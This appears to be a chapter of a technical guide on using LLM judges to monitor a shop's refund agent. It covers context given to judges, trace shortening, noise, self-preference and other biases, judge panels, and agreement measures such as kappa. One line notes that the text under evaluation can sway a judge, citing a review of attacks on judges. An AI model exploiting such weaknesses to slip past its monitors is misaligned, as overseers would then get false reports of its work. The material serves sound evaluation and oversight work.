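Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho used seven public datasets to test the effect of what the judge sees. They kept the judge the same and varied whether it received the material that the output had to respect, such as a source document or an instruction.

In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not answer the question. A judge that received only this reply found no error in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range starting at $100 to $300 per square foot.

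The clearest results come from 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) graded the claims with and without the document. Their balanced accuracy, which is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Providing the document improved accuracy far more than changing the judge did, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest.

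The judges that didn't see the document did slightly better than chance. Their prompts differed from claim to claim, and a model can recognize some false claims from general knowledge.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. Without the source article, Gemini flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences in a set of news summaries, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences and slightly fewer of the incorrect ones than before.

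On question answering, giving the judge the right source lowered the number of complaints about each error-free answer from 12.4 to 7.5, while giving it the source for a different answer raised the number to 20.9. A reference answer improved the verdicts on questions with a single correct answer, but placing a correct, human-written summary next to the news article raised false alarms from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated a sentence as unsupported when the reference summary didn't cover it.

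For the support agent, the judge should therefore receive the policy for the item in the order, and the team should check that the platform supplies the right one. A good reply to a similar case is a poor substitute for the policy, because many different replies can be correct.

### Revising on a blind judge's advice

Some systems send the judge's criticism back to the model that wrote the output and have it revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program can check, such as format. The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. After one round, the result depended on what the model had received:

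| What the model received | Requirements met after revision |
|---|---|
| Criticism from a judge without the instruction | 70% |
| Only a request to revise | 87% |
| Criticism from a judge with the instruction | 88% |
| An exact list of the failed requirements | 90% |

The model itself had the instruction throughout. When it revised using the blind judge's criticism, it met 90 requirements it had previously missed but missed 331 it had previously met. When it was only asked to revise, those numbers were 98 and 56. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68% over three rounds of revision with the blind judge.

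Withholding the entire task from the judge is an extreme case. In a more realistic test, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as happens when a company keeps them in a separate system prompt. The pass rate still fell by 8 points, whereas simply asking for a revision raised it by 6.

Results on two other tasks were less clear. On question answering, a judge that received the question but not the source lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while a bare request to revise lowered it by 3.0, and the two effects were hard to distinguish. On arithmetic, the bare request did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 19 points, so some of the damage can come from revision itself.

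The full context did not always help. With it, Gemini's advice did not clearly improve accuracy on either task, while advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by 16 points on one and 6 on the other. If the shop wants the agent to rewrite replies automatically, it needs a judge that has the policy and whose criticisms are usually right.

### When the evidence is buried

A judge that sees too little can be given the whole trace, which is easy for a refund with six spans but harder when an agent takes hundreds of steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of evaluator on choosing the better of two agent traces and found that performance fell sharply on long ones. Finding the exact step that went wrong is even harder. The method in *DeFA* (2026) found it in only 17% of traces with 33 to 130 steps. A larger input limit does not necessarily help, according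 to *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026), because the judge still has to find the relevant evidence.

One solution is to shorten the trace with code before judging it. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a system at Huawei that works in four steps:

1. Rules label the output of each step as normal, a warning or an error.
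2. Code replaces text that repeats an earlier step with a short reference.
3. If the trace is still longer than 50,000 characters, code cuts the longest outputs, starting with the normal steps. It keeps the sequence of steps and their inputs.
4. A judge grades the shortened trace in a single call.

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, this system reported a problem in 69 of 73 failed runs. A method that makes several model calls per trace found 68, at six times the cost. The rules alone found only 34, which fits the pattern that many failures raise no error. Because all 73 runs had failed, a judge that flagged every run would have scored 73, and the test can't measure the false-alarm rate.

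Shortening a trace can also hide silent failures, because it removes text from the normal steps first. The judge could still see from the sequence of steps that an eligibility check was missing, but it might not see an exclusion clause deep inside a long policy.

*Parsing the Stream* (2026) replaces the raw trace with a running record of the agent's state, which code updates after each event. A language model answered monitoring questions with 0.85 to 0.87 accuracy from this record, compared with 0.48 from the raw trace, and the record used about a fourteenth of the tokens. The raw trace was capped in length, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

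Selecting passages from the source seems safer than having a model paraphrase it. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the errors, against 92.7% with the full source, and made slightly more false complaints. A small model matched the complaints to the errors, so these detection rates are less certain than the results on labelled claims. On a different dataset, having the judge restate the source before grading lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

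### One call per step

Another approach is to judge each span in a separate call. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, combined such calls with a few checks on the whole run. On 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors, they compared this method with a single call over the full trace, using GPT-5.4 as the judge in both.

On research tasks, 82% of the spans that the researchers' method flagged contained a marked error, compared with 29% for the single call. On longer programming tasks, the figures were 86% and 7%. The single call also failed on 6% of the research traces and 23% of the programming traces because those traces exceeded the model's input limit. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their test measured how well each method located errors, not whether it could distinguish failed runs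 from sound ones.

Judging spans separately narrows the view again, so a judge of the refund span needs the neighbouring spans to notice a missing eligibility check. False alarms also add up, because by default the Deepchecks method fails a trace if any span in it fails. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound spans and its errors are independent, the share of sound traces that fail is

1 − 0.99^*n*

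for a trace with *n* spans. That is 6% for the six-span refund and 70% for a trace of 120 spans.

### Judges with tools

A judge can also be an agent that searches the trace and consults other systems. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge with tools, unlike an ordinary one, can obtain evidence missing from its prompt. At the shop, such a judge could query the payment system to check whether the €60 had left the account, even if the trace showed only "accepted".

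Tools have had mixed results in searching long recordings. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), people wrote pairs of nearly identical computer tasks and recorded themselves doing each one. Swapping the two recordings in a pair produces runs that look complete but don't do what the instruction asked. The median run has 121 steps.

It was almost impossible to tell from the runs alone which ones had failed. A judge without the instruction had a balanced accuracy of 49.0%, no better than chance. A judge with the instruction but only the final screenshot did about the same, at 49.1%.

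On the 528 hardest cases, the researchers compared judges that received the whole run in one prompt with judges that could open files and screenshots as needed:

| Judge model | Whole run in one prompt | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

These figures are balanced accuracies. Tools raised GPT-5.5's score considerably but lowered the scores of both open-weight models in the table. The judges without tools received reduced screenshots, and the surrounding software differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Newer models may also use tools better.

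GPT-5.5 with tools read about 514,000 tokens and cost $0.40 per run on average. At that price, judging a 1% sample of the shop's traffic would cost about $400 a day, but the shop's traces are much shorter and should cost less.

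## Systematic and random errors when one model grades another

A judge can receive the full refund trace and still grade it wrongly. Its error may be bias, a consistent lean in one direction, or noise, variation between verdicts on the same input. Suppose a reply deserves a 4 on a seven-point scale, and five calls to the judge return 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4. The average is 5, so the bias is about +1, and the scatter around 5 is noise:

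score = deserved score + bias + noise

Averaging *m* independent calls divides the standard deviation of the noise by √*m* and leaves the bias unchanged.

With pass/fail verdicts, noise can also distort the average. Suppose 5% of the shop's traces fail and the judge gives the wrong verdict on a random 4% of both sound and failing traces. It correctly flags 4.8% of all traces (0.05 × 0.96) and wrongly flags another 3.8% (0.95 × 0.04). The chart shows a failure rate of 8.6% because there are far more sound traces than failing ones to misjudge.

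### What repeated calls can fix

A team can measure noise by sending the same prompts to the judge twice and counting the verdicts that change. Suppose 12% of them do. How much a majority vote helps depends on how the uncertainty is spread:

| | Every trace slightly uncertain | A few traces are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the less usual verdict | 6.4% on every trace | 50% on 24% of traces, 0% on the rest |
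| Verdicts that change between two single calls | 12% | 12% |
| Verdicts that change between two votes of three | 2.3% | 12% |

Voting does not help in the right-hand column, because each verdict there is like a coin toss and the majority of three is just as random. Split votes are still useful because they show which traces a person should read.

In the experiments described earlier, doubling the calls per reply cut the largest error in Saha and colleagues' test by almost exactly the factor of √2 that the formula predicts, but voting did not help Mohammadi's step judge, whose misses were mostly consistent.

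We can learn little about random error from the larger 2026 studies of bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on medical answers but ran each judging condition once. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models respond to child-safety risks, repeated everything three times. But each repetition generated new answers, so the spread between runs combines variation in the answers with variation in the grading. The shop can avoid this by sending the same stored traces to the judge more than once.

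### Order, length and leniency

Position bias is a judge's preference for a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers measure it by showing the judge two responses in both orders. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way on pairs of responses of about equal quality. Its baseline figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same response in both orders for about 84% of pairs, Kimi K2 Thinking for 22%, and the small Llama 3.2 3B for 1%.

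A live evaluator grades one reply at a time, so it can't favor a reply for coming first or second, but the order of the questions can still affect its grades. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, had four small models answer four yes/no questions in three different orders for each of 49 cases. Reordering the questions cut agreement with the expected answers by up to 25 percentage points. One model, phi4-mini, was stable when the order was reversed but lost 11.2 points overall when the questions were shuffled. The shop's prompt avoids this problem because it asks only one question.

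Length bias is a judge's tendency to grade longer replies higher than their content deserves. It can affect scores for single outputs as well as comparisons between pairs. In Ansari and colleagues' study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 0.59 points on a five-point scale, but a longer medical answer may be more complete. On risky requests, by contrast, Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that failing responses were generally longer, and human labels showed the same pattern. A correlation between length and score is therefore weak evidence of bias. It is better to test for bias by changing the length while holding the content fixed, or by pairing answers with unrelated questions. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment of the second kind by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, in which long responses still scored highly.

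Leniency is a judge's general tendency to pass work that should fail. It matters more when a judge scores single live outputs than when it compares pairs, because a judge that is equally generous to two responses can still rank them correctly, while every undeserved pass raises the pass rate. Dussert found that small models asked to answer "true" (compliant) or "false" tended to answer "true" even when the response broke a rule. Sometimes the model named the violation in its written reason and still passed the response. A team can search for such contradictions without human labels, for example by looking for "does not" or "missing" in the reasons attached to passes. Someone has to read the matches, because some will use those words without describing a violation.

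### When the judge is told who wrote the text

A judge model can grade the same text differently depending on who it is told wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues tested this with ten models in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Each model repeatedly chose 20 story constraints from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, such as descriptions of a character or an event. The models then graded the selections one at a time on a seven-point scale. Because the models did not write the sentences, writing style could not reveal which model had chosen them.

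The study paired each judge's own selections with selections by others that the judge had scored about equally when it had no authorship information. It presented every selection twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher on average with the "own" label, whether or not the label was true. The actual author had no detectable effect. Six of the ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label than with no label, and lower scores with the "another language model" label than with no label.

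In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label had a smaller effect. It raised the overall quality score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

A live evaluator can create such a label by accident. If the shop asks its agent to "check your previous reply" in the same conversation, the request labels the reply as the model's own work. A separate judge call with neutral wording removes that label. The text under evaluation can also influence the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) documents this weakness in a review of attacks on judges.

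Hiding which model wrote each answer does not make a judge impartial. Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored their own answers by 1.24 rank positions when the names were hidden and by 1.15 when they were shown.

### From higher marks to bias

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to grade its own outputs more favourably than they deserve. The simplest argument that judges have it goes like this:

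1. A judge gives its own outputs higher marks than it gives other models' outputs.
2. Its own outputs are no better than the others.
3. The judge therefore favours its own outputs.

The second premise often fails. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first. A fair judge would put the best answer at the top even if it had written that answer, so a high self-ranking does not by itself show favouritism. A low self-ranking does not rule it out either, because a weak model may rank its own answers near the bottom and still place them higher than they deserve.

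Researchers have tried to hold answer quality equal by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge, using failures that a program can verify, matching answers by quality, or removing the writing. These methods give different results.

### The same answers before eight judges

Ansari and colleagues kept the answers fixed. Eight models from four developers answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked. Each model then received all eight answers to a question, without names and in random order, scored them on five criteria and ranked them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

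rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

Since 1 is the best rank, a positive number means the judge ranked its own answer higher than the outsiders did. Score bias compares the same judges' scores from 0 to 5.

| Judge | Rank bias | Score bias | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
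| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The average rank bias was 1.22 positions, and every judge's bias was positive. The figures in the last column imply that GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, while outside judges gave them about 4.7. Opus had a smaller bias, but outside judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0, so it could have gained at most about one position, and it gained nearly all of it.

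Scores matter more than ranks to an operator who grades single outputs, and the evidence for self-preference in scores is mixed. Terra ranked its own answers highly but gave them lower scores than the other judges did. A judge that is harsh on every answer would do the same, so one judge's score bias combines self-preference with general leniency or harshness. Averaging the bias over all eight judges largely removes the effect of leniency, because each judge scores both its own answers and the others'. The average is +0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. However, these judges saw all eight answers, which a live evaluator doesn't have.

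The preference persisted through several changes to the test. Without the five criteria, the average rank bias was 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions, and showed no clear trend as conversations grew longer.

Keeping the answer fixed rules out the possibility that a judge looks biased only because it writes good answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right. Suppose a model tends to begin medical answers with the exceptions and ranks such answers highly when it grades. Judges with other priorities will rank its answers lower, which produces a positive rank bias even if physicians would agree with the model's ranking. The study did not compare the judges with physicians, so it shows that judges strongly favor their own answers but not how much of that preference is error.

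### Failures that a program can verify

When the correct verdict is known, a judge's errors can be separated from its disagreements with other judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used two benchmarks with criteria that a program can check. One tests whether a response follows instructions such as "no commas", and the other whether code passes a set of tests. Twelve models judged single outputs against one yes/no criterion at a time, much as the shop's judge does.

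The researchers considered only criteria that an output had really failed, and measured how often the judge passed them. Their measure of self-preference is

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes ÷ average share for unrelated models

If a judge passes 12% of its own failed outputs and 8% of those from unrelated models, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1, so the ratio separates self-preference from general leniency.

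On the instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On the code, eight judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 20, but it also graded 97% of the code criteria correctly, the best result in the group. A judge that makes few mistakes can therefore still have a large ratio if most of those mistakes occur when it grades its own work.

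Test difficulty could also produce apparent self-preference, because a strong coding model fails mostly on difficult tests, where any judge would find the mistake hard to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the outputs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still 13.7 in the hardest group. For another OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, the ratio dropped from 6.0 to 1.1 in that group, although it stayed higher in the easier ones. Difficulty therefore explains some of the apparent self-preference, but not all of it.

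The researchers also tested medical chat with criteria written by people, such as whether a response communicates clearly. They had no verified answers, so they used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that lower a response's score when met. The shop's question about unsupported promises is a criterion of this kind, so its wording doesn't protect against self-preference.

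On the instruction benchmark, open-weight judges showed much stronger self-preference when they compared two responses directly than when they graded each one separately. Pairwise tests may therefore overstate self-preference in a live evaluator that grades one output at a time.

### Matched quality and missing prose

Yang and colleagues tried to compare only answers that were equally good. They had two models that were not used elsewhere in the study score 2,000 responses to everyday requests, and treated two responses as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. They then measured how often a judge chose its own response in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a given response in similar pairs where it had written neither.

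Eight of the 20 judges favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three were close to neutral. Scores ranged from +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the neutral three, almost always changed its choice when the order of the responses changed, so its neutrality reflects not fairness but position bias or an inability to tell the responses apart.

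The matching depends on the accuracy of the two models that set the scores. Human experts agreed with the models' decisions about which responses were equal in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases. The remaining differences in quality between matched responses could shift a result in either direction.

In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 on code but close to 1 on instructions and medical chat. The same model can favour its own work on one task and not on another, so the shop can't look up a single correction for its judge.

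Chae and colleagues removed the prose altogether. In the unlabelled part of their story experiment, seven of the ten judges gave higher average scores to their own selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but most other judges also rated its selections highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the average preference for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points.

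An analysis that included all ten judges and let the effect vary by judge also found no significant average preference, but the effect varied considerably between judges. Some may favour themselves while others do the reverse, which the average would hide. Story selections also lack the phrasing and formatting of ordinary replies. If those features cause self-preference, that would help explain why it largely disappeared for the stories but persisted in the medical answers.

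Roytburg and colleagues go further in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026). According to Chae and colleagues, the paper attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty on hard questions. For example, a model that misunderstands a refund rule may write a wrong reply and then miss the error when grading it. It would miss the same error in any other model's reply, but its own replies benefit more because they contain that error more often. Pombal and colleagues' grouping by difficulty addresses part of this explanation, but it measures difficulty for the whole set of judges rather than for each judge.

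For the operator, the undercount of failures matters more than its cause. A judge that can't detect errors caused by its own misunderstandings will report too few failures for an agent that shares them, whether or not the judge favors its own outputs.

### When bias leaves the conclusion standing

Self-preference does not always invalidate a comparison. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to grade responses to 500 risky prompts, including responses by those same models. They repeated the comparison with different weights and with each judge alone. The broad conclusions held except when Gemini was the only judge.

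Judges still showed bias in individual verdicts. In 7,489 decisions, they were less likely to flag a response as unacceptable when it came from their own model family (related models from one developer). The analysis adjusted for each judge's strictness and each responding model's overall failure rate. The effect was −0.350 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a flag by e^−0.350 = 0.70. A flag rate of 30% would fall to about 23%.

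The conclusions held because the models differed by far more than that, with overall failure rates ranging from 2.3% to 58.0%. An operator comparing two versions of a working agent usually sees a much smaller difference.

### The agent moves to the judge's family

Suppose the shop's judge is a model from family B, and the team switches the agent from a family A model to a family B model. The judge's flag rate then drops from 5.0% to 3.6%, and the quality chart rises.

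The same-family effect in CAREBench would produce this result even without any improvement. A rate of 5% is odds of 0.0526, and multiplying those odds by 0.70 gives 0.037, or a rate of 3.6%. The effect may be larger or smaller at the shop, or even have the opposite sign, in which case the chart would understate a real improvement.

To find out, the team can first run both agents on the same customer requests in a test environment, so that a change in traffic can't explain the difference. It can then have a judge from a third family grade both sets of traces. The results might be:

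| | Old agent flagged | New agent flagged | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family B | 5.0% | 3.6% | −1.4 points |
| Judge from family C | 6.0% | 5.9% | −0.1 points |

Judge C's higher overall rate doesn't matter, since the comparison is between the changes. The changes differ by 1.3 points, which suggests that most of the apparent improvement depends on the choice of judge. A judge from family A would be a poor choice for this test because it might favour the old agent.

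The table can't prove that judge B is wrong, because B may detect an improvement that judge C misses. People should therefore read the traces on which the two judges disagree, without knowing which agent produced them. Judge B favours the new agent if it has passed many of that agent's real failures but few of the old agent's, and is lenient if it misses failures by both at the same rate.

Reading only random traces would take much longer. People would need to grade about 3,300 traces from each agent, even if they made no mistakes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 5.0% to 3.6%.

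The team can also test the judge by planting the same 100 unsupported promises in sound replies by each agent. If judge B misses 20 of them in the old agent's replies and 40 in the new agent's, its ratio, as Pombal and colleagues define it, is 2. The planted sentences should fit each agent's style, or the judge may catch them because the style differs.

Finally, the team can look at results that involve no judge, such as refunds without an eligibility check, refunds of the wrong amount, and customers who return with the same problem. Improvement on all of these would support the chart. But they cover only some kinds of failure and are little help in judging the wording of a reply.

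### Panels and the errors they share

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on the instruction benchmark, and was at least as accurate as each member. Including accurate judges helped more than including a variety of families.

How much a panel of judges helps depends on whether its members make different mistakes. Suppose every judge gives the wrong verdict on 20% of traces. The errors might all be independent, or half of each judge's errors might fall on the same 10% of traces, which mislead every judge, while the rest are independent.

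| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

With shared errors, the majority can never be wrong on fewer than 10% of traces, however many judges the shop pays for.

A result from software security suggests that shared errors can be common. Dar (2026) examined four models' judgements of whether 2,737 warnings in the SastBench benchmark pointed to real vulnerabilities, in *Taxi*, a report on a system for analysing agent traces. All four models were wrong on 574 of the warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors had been independent.

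Some of the 574 may not be errors. One code repository accounts for 265 of them, and its labels are doubtful because the benchmark lists few of the repository's warnings as real vulnerabilities, yet the code the models cited looks exploitable. Without that repository, all four models were wrong 309 times, compared with about 65 expected. The models were inspecting code rather than grading replies, so the size of the effect may differ for a panel of judges. Still, their errors were not independent, even though three of the models came from different developers.

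The weights in a panel also matter. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose theirs to match human labels, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 0.70, GPT-5.4 0.25 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.05. The panel flags a response if its weighted score, on a scale from 1 to 5, is at least 1.7. If Opus gives a 2 and the others give a 1, the score is 1.7 and the panel flags the response. If Opus gives a 1 and the others give a 3, the score is 1.6 and the response passes. Such a panel has most of Opus's biases, although removing Opus did not change the broad ranking of models.

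A team can send disagreements between judges to a human reviewer instead of settling them by vote. Dussert proposes this whenever the variance of the judges' scores exceeds a threshold, but has not yet tested whether the disputed cases are the ones that need attention. The method can catch noise and the biases of individual judges, but not an error that all of them share, because a unanimous wrong verdict never reaches the reviewer. The team should therefore also have people read a small random sample of the traces on which the judges agree.

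## Whether a judge agrees with people

The usual way to check a judge is to have people grade some of the same traces and compare the verdicts. The shop first has to decide whether the judge's verdicts should match those of one expert, the majority of several graders, or the customers, or should follow the written refund policy.

These targets can conflict, for instance when a refund that breaches the policy pleases the customer. One expert grades quickly and fairly consistently, but a judge tuned to that person's grades also learns their quirks. Biskupski and Kleber compared 37 models with labels from a single annotator, so their scores measure agreement with that annotator. A majority vote reduces the effect of any one grader's quirks but can overrule the one grader who spotted a subtle fault. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes measuring customer satisfaction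 with surveys, separately from rubric grades. For the shop's question about unsupported promises, the natural target is the written policy, with one person authorized to interpret it.

### One reply, two defensible grades

Careful graders can disagree even when they check a reply against a written policy. Suppose the policy reads "We send refunds to the original payment method within 5 working days", and the agent tells the customer, "You should have your €60 back within about a week." One grader passes the reply because five working days are a week, and "should" and "about" make it an estimate. Another fails it because the policy covers only when the shop sends the money, and the bank may take several more days to credit it. Neither grade is a mistake, because the rubric requires the policy to support the statement but doesn't specify whether a reasonable inference counts as support.

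Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where the criteria allow more than one reasonable rating of the same item. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single grader may find both answers defensible. Most grading forms make that grader pick one anyway, and the label doesn't record the doubt. If 30% of graders choose "failure", perhaps all of them are sure of it, or perhaps nobody is sure it is a failure, and 60% find both answers reasonable and choose at random. The labels would look the same in either case.

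Comparing picks can make the wrong judge look best. Take 100 replies, of which 10 are clear failures, 60 are clearly sound and 30 are borderline. The person and both judges agree on the clear cases and differ only on the borderline ones:

| | Person | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers it finds reasonable for borderline replies | Both | Both | Only "sound" |
| Verdict when it has to pick one | Sound | Failure | Sound |
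| Agreement with the person's picks | | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement on which replies could reasonably count as failures | | 100% | 70% |

If the shop wants to review every reply that could reasonably count as a failure, judge A finds all 40, while judge B, which looked perfect, finds 10.

Guerdan and colleagues found such reversals when they tested eight commercial models, now dated, on eleven rating tasks. On a toxic-comment task, the usual comparison ranked Claude Sonnet 3.5 first and Mistral Small seventh. But Mistral Small best reproduced people's decisions about which comments to filter, and Claude's consistency with those decisions was 30% worse. The datasets contained only the answers people picked, so the researchers simulated different possibilities for which answers people would have found reasonable, and the results show how badly the usual comparison can go wrong but not how often.

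The simplest remedy is to tell both the graders and the judge how to resolve borderline cases. The shop could add this rule to its rubric: "A date by which the customer will have the money needs explicit support." If no such rule is possible, graders can mark every answer they find reasonable, though this takes more effort. In the experiments, collecting both kinds of label for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting them for every item.

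### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of traces on which two graders give the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95% of the shop's traces are sound, a judge that approves everything agrees with an accurate human grader 95% of the time and never finds a failure.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

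κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept the same flag rate but flagged traces at random. If one grader flags a share *a* of the traces and the other a share *b*, then

*p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

For the judge that approves everything, *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0, so *p*ₑ = 0.95 and κ = (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement.

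The table compares that judge with one that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%:

| Judge | Share of traces that fail | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5% | 95% | 0 |
| 80% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 5% | 97% | 0.72 |
| The same | 1% | 98% | 0.41 |
| The same | 50% | 89% | 0.78 |

At a failure rate of 5%, the two judges have nearly the same agreement with people but clearly different kappas. However, kappa changes with the failure rate even when the judge stays the same. A judge's kappa will usually be higher on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad traces than on live traffic, so the shop should also report sensitivity and specificity.

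Some real judges approve nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models check model-written feedback on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. At a failure rate of 5%, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with people 92% of the time and have a kappa of 0.21.

A low kappa can also mean that the sample contained too few failures to test the judge. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), which covers emotional-support chatbots, the judge and people gave one system's dialogues exactly the same rating 86.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.19. People had rated nearly every dialogue highly, so the sample could hardly show whether the judge would recognise a bad one.

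### A rule and a judge on the same traces

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) compared a judge with a rule written in code. Three models produced 1,917 traces by answering questions about where functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. The rule passed an answer if every file path, identifier and number in it also appeared in a tool result. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, received the whole trace and decided whether it supported every factual claim in the answer.

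They agreed on 77.6% of the traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The rule passed 20.9% of the answers and the judge 6.4%, so chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4%. These percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rule passes | 47 | 354 |
| Rule fails | 76 | 1,440 |

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats the rule's condition as necessary but not sufficient. The counts don't fit that conclusion, because the judge passed more answers that broke the rule (76) than answers that satisfied it (47).

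The two evaluators check different things. A refusal to answer passes the rule because it contains no identifiers. The rule also doesn't detect when an answer combines the right names in the wrong way. A rule that compares text can also reject a correct answer, such as a reply that says €60 when the shop's refund tool returned "6000" in cents. The comparison includes no human grades, so it doesn't show which evaluator was right more often.

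### Criteria that change during grading

People can change their criteria as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed nine practitioners using a tool that suggests criteria, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades, and looks for evaluators that match those grades. Participants graded lists of names that a model had extracted from 100 tweets. They needed criteria to grade the lists, but they worked out those criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift.

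Participants' criteria changed in two ways, each seen in five people. Some wanted to add a criterion when they came across a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two people at first failed any list that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

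A grader at the shop might at first fail every reply that gives an arrival date. After 40 traces, the grader notices that nearly all of them include "about a week" and starts allowing it. The first 40 labels now follow a different rule from the rest, so no judge can match both sets.

The later *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions whether revised criteria are always better, and asks how much of the change is real drift and how much is a reaction to the outputs people happened to see. At the shop, a reply that breaks the policy is still faulty even if most replies break it the same way, so the person who interprets the policy should approve any loosening of the rubric.

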